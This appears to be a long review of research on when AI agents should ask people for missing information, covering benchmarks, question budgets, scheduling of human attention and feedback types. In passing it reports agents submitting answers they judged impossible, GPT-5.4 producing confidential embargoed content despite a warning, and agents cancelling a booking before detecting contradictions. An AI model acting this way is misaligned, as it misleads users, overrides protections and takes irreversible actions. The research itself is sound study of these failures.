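Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, an agent resolves four of a task's five blockers (80% recall) but needs 50 questions to do so (8% precision). Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average would be 44%.

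The table shows how four models did. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent must ask | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
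| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software changes** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The share of tasks solved falls more steeply than recall because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass, and a database task has four on average. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each blocker, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs. A moderate weakness at noticing gaps can therefore produce a very low score. The same agents would probably do much better on tasks with a single gap.

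Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs and found that model families failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely asked questions, averaging between 1.0 and 1.8 per task, and having the option to ask barely changed how they failed. They mostly reasoned from a false assumption that they never checked. They quickly settled on a table, column or definition and based everything else on it.

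Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to match a blocker. The answers did help it act. When it couldn't ask, 56% of its tool-use failures came from never making the decisive call, compared with 18% when it could. But most of its remaining tool-use failures were calls with wrong details.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one of the four models to state in its reasoning that a task was impossible, and it sometimes submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this kind of behaviour in 45% of the failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal, based on only 20 runs in which it had no way to ask. Submitting something may have been the only way to finish those runs. When Claude could ask, the share was still 40%, also out of 20 runs, which is better evidence that it can recognise a problem without acting on it.

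### Training a model to ask

The same team then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for each question about a real blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, a deduction that protects precision. To reward recall, it also received points at the end of the task equal to the share of blockers it had asked about, such as 0.75 for three out of four.

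After training on 120 tasks, the model had higher precision and recall on 30 new tasks of the same type and solved more of them. A version trained only on database queries also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing gaps it cannot fill. The transfer at least rules out that it memorised a list of typical database questions.

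However, every task in both sets contains at least three blockers, so a model could also gain by learning that something is always missing. The points encourage this because, even without the final reward, a question is worth asking if its chance p of hitting a blocker satisfies 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or p > 25%. The final reward lowers that threshold further. A model trained this way might repeatedly question a person about a clear request, and a benchmark without clear requests would not reveal it.

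### Newer models

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. On the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain, Muse Wonder 1.0 led in early December 2026 with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.0. The leaderboard does not label the score, which is probably the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the leaderboard but had 24% across both types of task in the original results, so the set-up or scoring has evidently changed. Comparisons within the leaderboard are safer, and its best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

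If the score is the share of tasks solved, the leading model loses at most about 20 percentage points by failing to ask, whereas the April models lost between 51 and 81. The claim that leading agents cannot tell when to ask is out of date for this benchmark. How they improved is less clear. Better problem-solving may account for some of the gain, and developers may have trained their models on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public.

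### Tasks where asking is wrong

A good trigger must also not fire when nothing is missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, released July 2026) tests for this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop. In one pair, for example, a file's own details date it to 2024 but the official register dates it to 2025. The agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and either refuses the other or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

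The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. Skill at the two was almost unrelated. If anything, a model that completed the sound version of a task was slightly less likely to stop at the flawed version. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly at stopping, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting and worse at stopping. The tested models date from before the second half of 2026, so current ones may well score higher, as they do on HiL-Bench.

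The kind of problem mattered more than when it appeared. Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of those pairs on average, and worst when two sources conflicted, passing 28%. When sources conflict, an agent can pick one and continue, but it has nothing to call when the tool it needs is missing.

An uncertainty trigger should run before any action the agent cannot undo, not only before the agent gives its final answer. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. By then, asking a question could not save the original booking.

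### Judging and acting

Agents also ask less in practice than their answers to hypothetical questions suggest. Pochampally showed ten models short scenarios with a proposed action and asked whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models then received 48 of the scenarios as real tasks with simulated tools, and they could always question the user. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash were 40.0% and 6.7%.

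The two settings differed in three ways, any of which could have caused the drop. In the real tasks, the model did not see the proposed action, had to construct its own, and received no reminder about permission. Most of the scenarios concerned permission, and annotators judged a fact to be missing in only 8 of the 149 where a majority agreed. The result is a good reason not to test a trigger by asking a model whether it would ask, but it gives only indirect evidence about missing facts.

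Agreement with human judges is another unreliable test. Pochampally wrote a rule that only looked for certain words, such as those suggesting risk, and it matched the annotators' majority choice in 69.1% of scenarios. Only two of the ten models did better. But when one important feature of a scenario changed, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule changed its decision in 9 of 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded in 46% to 71%. A harness that searches requests for words like "appropriate" or "recent" could also look accurate but fail to detect missing information when a request is worded differently.

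### Poor judgement or a habit of guessing?

Trinh and colleagues blame benchmarks that score only the final result for much of agents' failure to ask about missing information. On such a benchmark, an agent that guesses a missing value scores whenever the guess is right, while an agent that stops to ask scores nothing. Developers who train for high scores would then be teaching their models to guess. The explanation is plausible, but Trinh and colleagues do not test it, which would require training otherwise identical models with and without rewards based only on the final result.

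Their results can be used to test a narrower claim, that agents notice the gaps and have merely learned not to mention them. If so, new instructions should be enough to get them to ask questions, and most of the questions should be relevant.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up, changed the instructions in the harnesses that people actually use. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks with its standard settings, and 53% when the instructions said it must ask or it would fail, and no longer let it infer answers from existing code. Its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per run. A change of wording cannot give a model a new ability, so Codex must already have been able to find many of these gaps.

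Agents failed to ask questions partly because of their harnesses. Some harnesses discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started to write code, and agents used an added question tool more readily than the built-in one. In such cases, the low score partly reflects a product designer's decision about when to interrupt users.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 responded much less. The best instructions that Trinh and colleagues found raised it from 3% to 15%, and the strong wording that worked on Codex added only about one question per run. Claude often stayed silent because it thought it could infer the answer from the existing code, and it did better when the instructions forbade such inferences. That looks like a failure of judgement about which facts the code can supply. The earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6 also suggest poor judgement. It asked 4.7 questions per software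 task, more than any of the other three models, but only 26% of them concerned a real blocker. An agent that knew what was missing but hesitated to ask would have asked fewer and better questions.

Codex's large gain came from being told that it would fail unless it asked. This reveals that something is missing, which is always true in HiL-Bench. The same instruction might make Codex interrupt people over clear requests. Testing it on pairs like those in *AgentAbstain* would show whether it can tell when to ask or just asks more often.

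Liu and colleagues found further signs that an agent can notice a reason to stop and still continue. Where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown it to the agent. This figure alone doesn't show whether the agent continued out of habit or failed to understand the importance of what it saw. But in one run GPT-5.4 had clearly registered the warning, since it repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway.

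A model can also be right to involve people rarely. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a maze shared with a person, where each turn either the model moved its own figure or the person moved theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol always moved its own figure first when its route was shorter or the routes were equal, and it involved the person in 82.5% of games when the person's route was shorter. Two other capable models behaved similarly, while a weak one, Command R, involved the person regardless of who was closer. The study is small, and four of its authors were the human players, but it suggests that capable models can roughly follow the deferral rule when they can see the person's advantage, as they could on the maze map. In the pit-stop task, the analyst's advantage is knowing the number 23, and nothing in the database shows it.

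The evidence therefore suggests that habit is a large part of the explanation for Codex, and that poor judgement is a larger part for Claude. We don't yet know whether benchmarks created the habit, but the training experiment with the 32B model makes this more plausible, since 120 tasks with a different reward were enough to change how often and how well the model asked.

In a harness, a clear rule may work better than a general instruction to ask when unsure. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled whether to act or ask, they applied it correctly in at least 97% of cases. A rule for missing facts could require the agent to name the source of every value it puts into a query, and to ask about any value that comes from neither the request nor the records. The agent would then have to write "25 seconds, no source" before it could run the query. Pochampally's policies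 dealt with permission, so models may not apply a rule about missing facts as accurately. An agent could also invent a source, as GPT-5.4 did when it used a column that its notes said did not exist. But the harness can check whether a named source exists much more easily than it can check whether the agent's confidence is justified.

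## Weighing a hint against the cost of interrupting someone

An agent that has written "25 seconds, no source" has identified the missing fact, but it must still choose whether to search old reports for the cut-off, continue with the rest of the query or ask the analyst. Wang and colleagues modelled this choice mathematically, dividing time into equal periods. In each period, the agent can make one search or do one unit of other work. It can also submit a question, which waits until the person is free.

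### Search again or ask

Let p be the chance that the records contain the missing fact, and a the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p a (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p (1 − a)^k)

The numerator is the chance that the records contain the fact, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that k searches in a row fail, either because the records lack the fact or because every search missed it. Each failure makes it more likely that the records lack the fact, so q falls.

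With p = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the next search's chance falls to 0.21, 0.14 and 0.08. Suppose a search costs 1 unit, and a successful one saves the 6 units it would cost to interrupt the analyst and wait for the reply. Another search is then worthwhile as long as 6q is more than 1, where q is its chance of success. The first search saves 1.8 units on average and the second 1.3, but the third would save only 0.8, less than it costs, so the agent asks after two failed searches. It has a 45% chance of finding the cut-off in those two searches.

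This one-step rule simplifies the policy that Wang and colleagues derive. In their model, the agent can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with no other work left needs one threshold for how many searches may fail before it asks, and another for how many may fail before it stops searching and waits. The thresholds differ because the agent can avoid notifying the person only if it finds the answer before asking.

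One of their examples uses the same p and a, with a person who is free half the time. If a notification is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay, the agent should ask at once. If it is as bad as 8 periods, the agent should ask after three failures, and if it is as bad as 60, after six. Once the question is pending, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed, however bad the notification is. A harness that pauses the run at every question, as SemaClaw's does, prevents the agent from searching while it waits.

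### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can make asking early a better choice. In their example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact the agent needs, a single search settles whether they do, and the person is free half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately and do the work while the person answers. If the person isn't free, it should search in the meantime.

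This is because searching takes the agent's time, while answering takes the person's. For the busy agent, searching delays work it has to do anyway. The chance that the person ends up answering rises from 50% to 75%, but the total cost is lower.

In this example, the extra work changes the first move only if p is between 0.42 and about 0.53. Both agents should ask first below that range and search first above it. But when Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches and varied the costs, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of settings. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

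### Several agents sharing one person

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. When several agents have questions, the person has to choose which to answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated from each task alone, such as one based on how urgent the task is and how likely a search is to succeed, always gives the optimal order.

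The proof uses three tasks whose agents have no other work. The person is always available but answers only one question per period, and a single search is enough to determine whether the records contain the fact.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent one, while B's agent searches. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, even though neither A nor B has changed. Starting with B has an expected total cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for starting with A, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free to help C in the next period.

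An exact solution takes too long to compute for more than a few tasks. The pairwise policy that Wang and colleagues propose instead solves each task alone and each pair of tasks, and combines the results into an estimate of the total cost:

estimated cost = Σ V(i) + Σ [V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)]

Here V(i) is the lowest expected cost of task i when it doesn't share a person with another task, and V(i, j) is the lowest combined cost of tasks i and j when they share one. The second sum runs over all pairs, and the term in brackets is the cost added by sharing. For example, suppose two tasks need the person, who is free half the time, and their delays cost 4 and 1 per period. The task with the lower delay cost waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a cost of 2. In each period, the policy takes the actions that lead to the lowest estimated cost.

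Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum. It was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Little of this gain came from coordinating across tasks, since a policy that weighed searching against asking for each task separately was on average within 1.24% of the optimum. The saving from coordination grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3% with four to 12.1% with 48.

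Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. When searches were expensive, coordination saved an average of 11% if the person was rarely free and nothing if the person was always free. The saving when the person was rarely free varied widely across the ten sets of tasks.

The model assumes that human answers are correct, that a successful search never returns a wrong fact, and that the agent never acts on a guess. Every task therefore ends correctly, so the results show when a question saves time and effort, not when it improves accuracy. For accuracy, the agent still needs to estimate whether the person is more likely than it is to be right, as in the deferral rule.

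### When an answer arrives too late

An agent may guess and build on the guess, so an answer becomes less useful as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They gave agents 84 task descriptions, each missing a piece of information, and supplied it partway through in a message that began like an afterthought from the user. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the model normally needed with the full description. The agents couldn't ask questions, so their ability to notice the gap didn't affect the results.

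The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know exactly what to deliver, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
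| Short tool-use tasks, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the short tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, and learning it after the midpoint was useless. Gulati and colleagues' explanation is that an answer can only improve steps the agent hasn't yet taken or can still undo. By the same reasoning, 23 seconds of the analyst's time would be useful even at the end of the pit-stop task, because the agent only has to change one number in a finished query. But if the agent doesn't know whether the analyst wants one total or a comparison of teams, it should ask before writing anything.

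The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The results only partly support this. A late input seemed to hurt on the short tasks, but on code repair even an answer 90% of the way through gave better results than none. Some of the repair tasks took only one step, so their "late" answers arrived at the beginning, which makes lateness look less harmful than it is. The groups are also small, so the difference between 36% and 33% for inputs on the short tasks is about one case in 28. This study is not a good reason for an agent to stay silent when it discovers a gap late, as agents in HiL-Bench often do.

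Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper concludes that the models asked too late about goals. However, the evidence that learning the goal helps early on comes from the short tool-use tasks. On the office tasks, the models usually failed even with full information, so learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point, and asking earlier might not have helped.

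### Limiting the number of questions

A harness can also limit interruptions by setting a fixed budget of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of one, two and three questions per task on eight models. The tasks came from customer service and online shopping, and simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Questions that the company's rules required, such as identity checks, did not count towards the budget.

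Ask-F1 already penalises excess questions, but it treats all irrelevant ones alike. Zhang and colleagues charge more for some questions than for others:

cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model scores both surcharges from 0 to 1. Avoidability is high if the user has already given the answer or the agent could look it up. A clear question about a preference only the user knows costs little more than 1, while an equally clear request to confirm the customer's only order costs almost 2.

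To test this measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the judgements where they saw a difference, they found the higher-scoring conversation more tiring. Avoidability alone predicted their choice almost as well, at 74%. The number of words in the questions hardly predicted it, so needless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do.

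| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the total task score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Budgets seem to do little harm in the third column because it includes everything the agents could do without asking. The last column leaves this out and shows that a single question gave only about half the improvement that unlimited questions did. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a budget is better for users who would give up more than about two points of task score (out of 100) to avoid one unit of attention cost.

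The right limit on questions also depends on the model. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. When three points were deducted for each unit of attention used, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the attention they used by only 16%, so the harness has to enforce the limit.

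An agent with a budget can still waste its questions. Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the model checks each question against a record of the user's earlier answers and the facts its tools have found. At the same budget, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of score. The review removed 20% of the questions scored as low-value and only 5% of those scored as high-value. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

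Asking fewer questions isn't always the right aim. In the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of the requirements the user had withheld. They mostly needed to ask about more things.

### Learning when to call for help

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained a small model to decide when to use a limited amount of help. Their agent had to follow vague instructions to find objects in a simulated home, sometimes after someone had moved them. The help came from a stronger model that chose the next action or from a search over possible actions, not from a person.

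The first trigger tested was a simple one that called the stronger model whenever the estimated chance of success was low. On the harder tasks, this did worse than calling at random, with 42.5% success compared with 47.5%, at about one call per task. The stronger model would improve the situation, but the agent would get into difficulty again after taking over, and the trigger would fire again. A good trigger has to account for what the agent will do after the help ends.

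Min and colleagues' method learns this from records. They ran the agent on 1,000 training tasks, with help arriving at random moments, and recorded which situation each action led to. A program then set a price r for each call and calculated whether help was worthwhile in each recorded situation:

ask if extra chance of success > r × extra expected calls

The extra calls include any the agent would need later. Raising r makes calls rarer, so the program can adjust r until the expected number of calls fits the budget, without running the agent again. The researchers then trained a model to imitate these decisions on new tasks.

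On the harder tasks, the agent succeeded 30% of the time alone and 67.5% of the time with help at every step, which took 7.8 calls per task. With the trained trigger, it succeeded 62.5% of the time with one call, which was two fewer of the 40 test tasks than with constant help. On easier tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with 1.6 calls, the same as with help at every step.

A person could keep up with this rate of help, unlike the rate in Wei and colleagues' desktop runs. But the stronger model acted for the agent instead of giving it a hint. Creating the training records also took many thousands of calls, far more than people could reasonably answer. A simulated user could answer them, but the agent might then learn when to ask the simulator rather than when to ask a person.

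### How often deployed agents ask

Usage data from coding agents conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of that report by the software vendor Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message from the user.

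*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in sessions that open-source developers chose to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The gap is partly because Cosmic's figure covers only the hardest tasks. The two groups of users also differ, and the studies may count different things as questions.

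Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that Claude Code takes about ten actions per turn. If it asks a question in 3% of turns, it asks about one every 300 actions. This looks low, especially because the users in Baumann and colleagues' data corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Some of these replies supplied facts that the agent could have asked for, but others reported bugs that no question would have prevented, so the 46% figure doesn't measure how many more questions the agent should have asked.

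Many of the questions agents ask are requests for a choice or approval rather than for missing facts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to seek approval in 11%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%. The study also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

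*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project to speed up code for graphics processors. Claude Code asked the developer 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. The developer kept the work going, often by asking a question in return. At the turning points that the study could verify, the developer's question led the agent to take a measurement it could have taken earlier without help.

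## The kinds of feedback people can give

In that graphics-processor project, the developer's most useful replies were questions. Other people answer an agent with a simple "no", a corrected number or a worked example. These replies leave the agent with very different amounts of work.

### From "wrong" to a worked example

Suppose the agent has submitted a pit-stop count that uses a cut-off of 25 seconds. The table lists possible replies, roughly in order of how much information they give the agent.

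| Kind of reply | In the pit-stop task | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "That count is wrong." | Where the error is and how to fix it |
| Location of the error | "The problem is the cut-off." | The right cut-off |
| Nature of the error | "The cut-off is too high." | Which lower value is right |
| Corrected content | "Use 23 seconds." | Nothing more about the cut-off |
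| General strategy | "Look up definitions in last season's reports." | Whether the reports define a quick stop, and how |
| Demonstration | The analyst's own query for another season | Which parts of that query to reuse |

The differences are easy to count when a question has four possible answers. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the cut-off is 23 or 25 seconds, and whether the analyst wants the number of stops or the number of drivers who made them. It considers the four combinations equally likely and submits the number of stops under 25 seconds, but the analyst wanted the number under 23.

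If the analyst replies "wrong", three options remain, and the agent's next guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. "The cut-off is wrong" removes both options with 25 seconds, so the chance rises to one in two. "I want the number of stops under 23 seconds" leaves a single option. In bits, the usual unit of information, each reply is worth

information = log₂(options before / options after)

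or 0.4 bits for "wrong", 1 bit for the located error and 2 bits for the full correction. The agent could get more out of the located error by assuming that the analyst would have mentioned any other mistake, which would also leave one option. But a busy person may point out only the first mistake they notice.

The more options there are, the less the agent learns from "wrong". Suppose the cut-off could be any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60 and the agent guesses 25. "Wrong" leaves 59 values, "too high" leaves 24 and "use 23 seconds" leaves one. "Right" also leaves one, however many options there were. A yes-or-no reply is therefore most informative when the agent's answer has about an even chance of being right, and even then it carries only one bit of information.

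Strategies and demonstrations don't fit this count as well. Advice to check last season's reports rules out no cut-off by itself, but the agent can use it again for the next undefined term. The analyst's old query contains the number 23, but the agent has to recognise that the cut-off applies to the new task and the old season's dates don't.

Teachers have studied these distinctions for much longer than AI researchers have. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) borrows two schemes from research on learning. One separates verification, which only tells a learner whether an answer is right, from elaboration, which covers all other feedback. The other sorts feedback by whether it concerns the goal, the current attempt or the next step. For example, "Quick means under 23 seconds" gives the goal, "you have counted too many stops" describes the attempt, and "change the condition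 on the duration column" gives the next step.

Borges and colleagues also point out a weakness of rankings, a common way to collect human judgements for training. A ranking shows that answer A is better than answer B, but not how good either is or how to improve it. For example, an analyst might prefer a cut-off of 25 seconds to one of 30 when both are wrong. Feedback can also make performance worse, at least for human learners. Borges and colleagues cite a 1996 review in which it did so in 38% of cases.

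### What people say without being asked

People comment on a system's answers even when it hasn't asked them to. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such comments in a collection of real chats with 25 language models. They took the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange and removed any that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. The researchers sorted these cases into five categories: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praising the answer.

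The survey by Zou and colleagues divides feedback into four types. Evaluative feedback judges the output, for example with a rating. Corrective feedback edits or fixes the output, and guidance offers instructions, critiques or demonstrations. Implicit feedback is what the agent infers from a person's behaviour, for example when an analyst filters a table of results to show only stops under 23 seconds. Implicit feedback takes the person no extra effort, but the agent may misread it, since the analyst could have applied the filter for an unrelated reason.

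Baumann and colleagues, who collected the SWE-chat coding sessions, divide user pushback into three types. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the work. In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without explaining what to do instead. In a failure report, the user says the result doesn't work.

The table matches the five chat categories with their nearest equivalents in the other schemes.

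| In ordinary chats | After a wrong pit-stop count | Cases (of 101) | Zou and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "How many quick stops were there?" | 37 | Guidance | Correction, if the user objects |
| Asking for clarification | "Does that include the slow ones?" | 24 | No close match | Usually not pushback |
| Wrong, with a correction | "No, quick means under 23 seconds." | 18 | Corrective | Correction |
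| Wrong, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 | Evaluative | Rejection or failure report |
| Praise | "Great, thanks." | 9 | Evaluative | Not pushback |

Only 18 of the 101 cases combined an objection with a correction. The most common reaction was to rephrase the request, often without saying that the answer was wrong, so an agent could mistake the rephrasing for a new request and lose track of what has already failed. Rephrasings also vary in how much information they add. "How many stops took under 23 seconds?" supplies the missing cut-off, whereas "Please count the quick stops" adds nothing new.

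These figures describe what people volunteer, and people would probably give more corrections if asked directly. The figures also depend on the annotator's judgement. A second annotator who checked part of the sample agreed only moderately with the first on which messages were feedback (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), and chose the same category in 79% of the cases both had marked. A language model did worse when Don-Yehiya and colleagues had it search the same conversations. Of the 134 cases it reported, 58 were right, and it put only 38 of those in the right category.

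Silence is poor evidence that the user is satisfied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use for comparison a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which annotators had marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Praise is rare too, perhaps because, unlike a correction, it can't get the user a better answer. So an agent that needs to know whether its count is right has to ask.

In the coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues count a change of mind as a correction. "Actually, let's do X instead" falls into the same category as "you changed the wrong file", although in the first case the agent may have done exactly what the user asked. The high rate of pushback in these sessions is therefore not an error rate. A small language model assigned the labels. It matched human judgement on whether a message was pushback in 79% of cases, but on the type of pushback in only 67%, so the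 total is more reliable than any breakdown by type.

Pushback was most common in two groups of tasks, at 74% of prompts. One of these groups was work on the visible parts of websites and apps. That fits the idea that people mostly correct what an agent can't look up, since how a page should look often depends on the user's taste.

How much detail people give also depends on who they are. Zou and colleagues distinguish "lazy" users, who give little more than a verdict, from "informative" ones, who explain, demonstrate or do part of the work themselves. The most common user type in SWE-chat is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and corrects the details precisely. But SWE-chat's users are developers who chose to record and publish their sessions, so an agent in an ordinary office should expect vaguer replies.

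### Richer replies take more effort

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, measured the burden that more detailed replies place on people and how much those replies help a model. They asked 149 people to check descriptions of short video clips. Half of the descriptions were correct, a quarter had one error, 15% had two and 10% were completely wrong. Each participant had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips and used only one way of replying.

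For the false description "Person carries bags of books up the stairs", the four ways of replying worked as follows:

- **Yes/no:** the participant answers "no".
- **Error selection:** the participant marks the words "bags of books".
- **Error correction:** the participant replaces those words with "paper towels".
- **Free text:** the participant writes "Person carries paper towels up the stairs."

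Shahriari and colleagues excluded 13 people whose average quality score was below 60%. That left 136 people, with 31 in the error-selection group and 35 in each of the other groups. The analysis covers only descriptions that contained an error, because the rest needed no correction.

Yes/no feedback was fastest, followed by error selection (marking words). Error correction (replacing them) and free text were slowest, with no clear difference between them overall. Typing accounted for most of the extra time. Going from marking words to replacing them had about twice the effect of going from yes/no to marking words (effect sizes of 3.2 and 1.5).

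To score quality, the researchers divided each description into parts, such as the person, the action, the object and the place. A reply's score was the share of parts it correctly kept, fixed or removed. Yes/no replies could only score 0 or 1, while corrections and free text could score above 1 by adding accurate details. Free text had the highest average, and the other three methods did not differ clearly. Because the scale favored free text over yes/no replies, this ranking is less informative than the change within each method over time.

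People became faster with practice, mostly between the first and second quarters of the session. Quality did not fall until the last quarter, when it dropped most steeply for free text. Free text had scored highest of the four, but it fell below error selection and error correction. It also became faster to write than corrections, and participants seem to have started writing quick, careless sentences. Shahriari and colleagues suggest fatigue and boredom, which they did not measure directly, and the 30-minute limit may also have made some people hurry. The quality of corrections fell less, probably because correcting directs attention to particular words.

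The researchers then trained two video-and-text models to judge whether a description was accurate. The prompt contained the description and a person's reply to it. In another version, the language model Llama 3 first rewrote each reply as a full, corrected description.

| Reply in the prompt | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, original reply | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten reply | Video-LLaVA, original reply | Video-LLaVA, rewritten reply |
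|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Error selection | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Error correction | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Among the original replies, free text gave the best results with both models, but a yes or no provided most of the gain. Marking the incorrect words in a description did no better than yes/no, and with Video-LLaVA it did worse. Marking a word also indicates that the description is wrong, so the marks contained at least as much information as a yes or no. Either the model had trouble interpreting the marks or people made mistakes when marking.

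These accuracies are a poor guide to how the models would judge new clips on their own. The yes/no prompt included the user's answer, "no", before the question of whether the description was accurate, so the model could copy that answer. The test also used only ten clips, too few to rank methods that are a few points apart.

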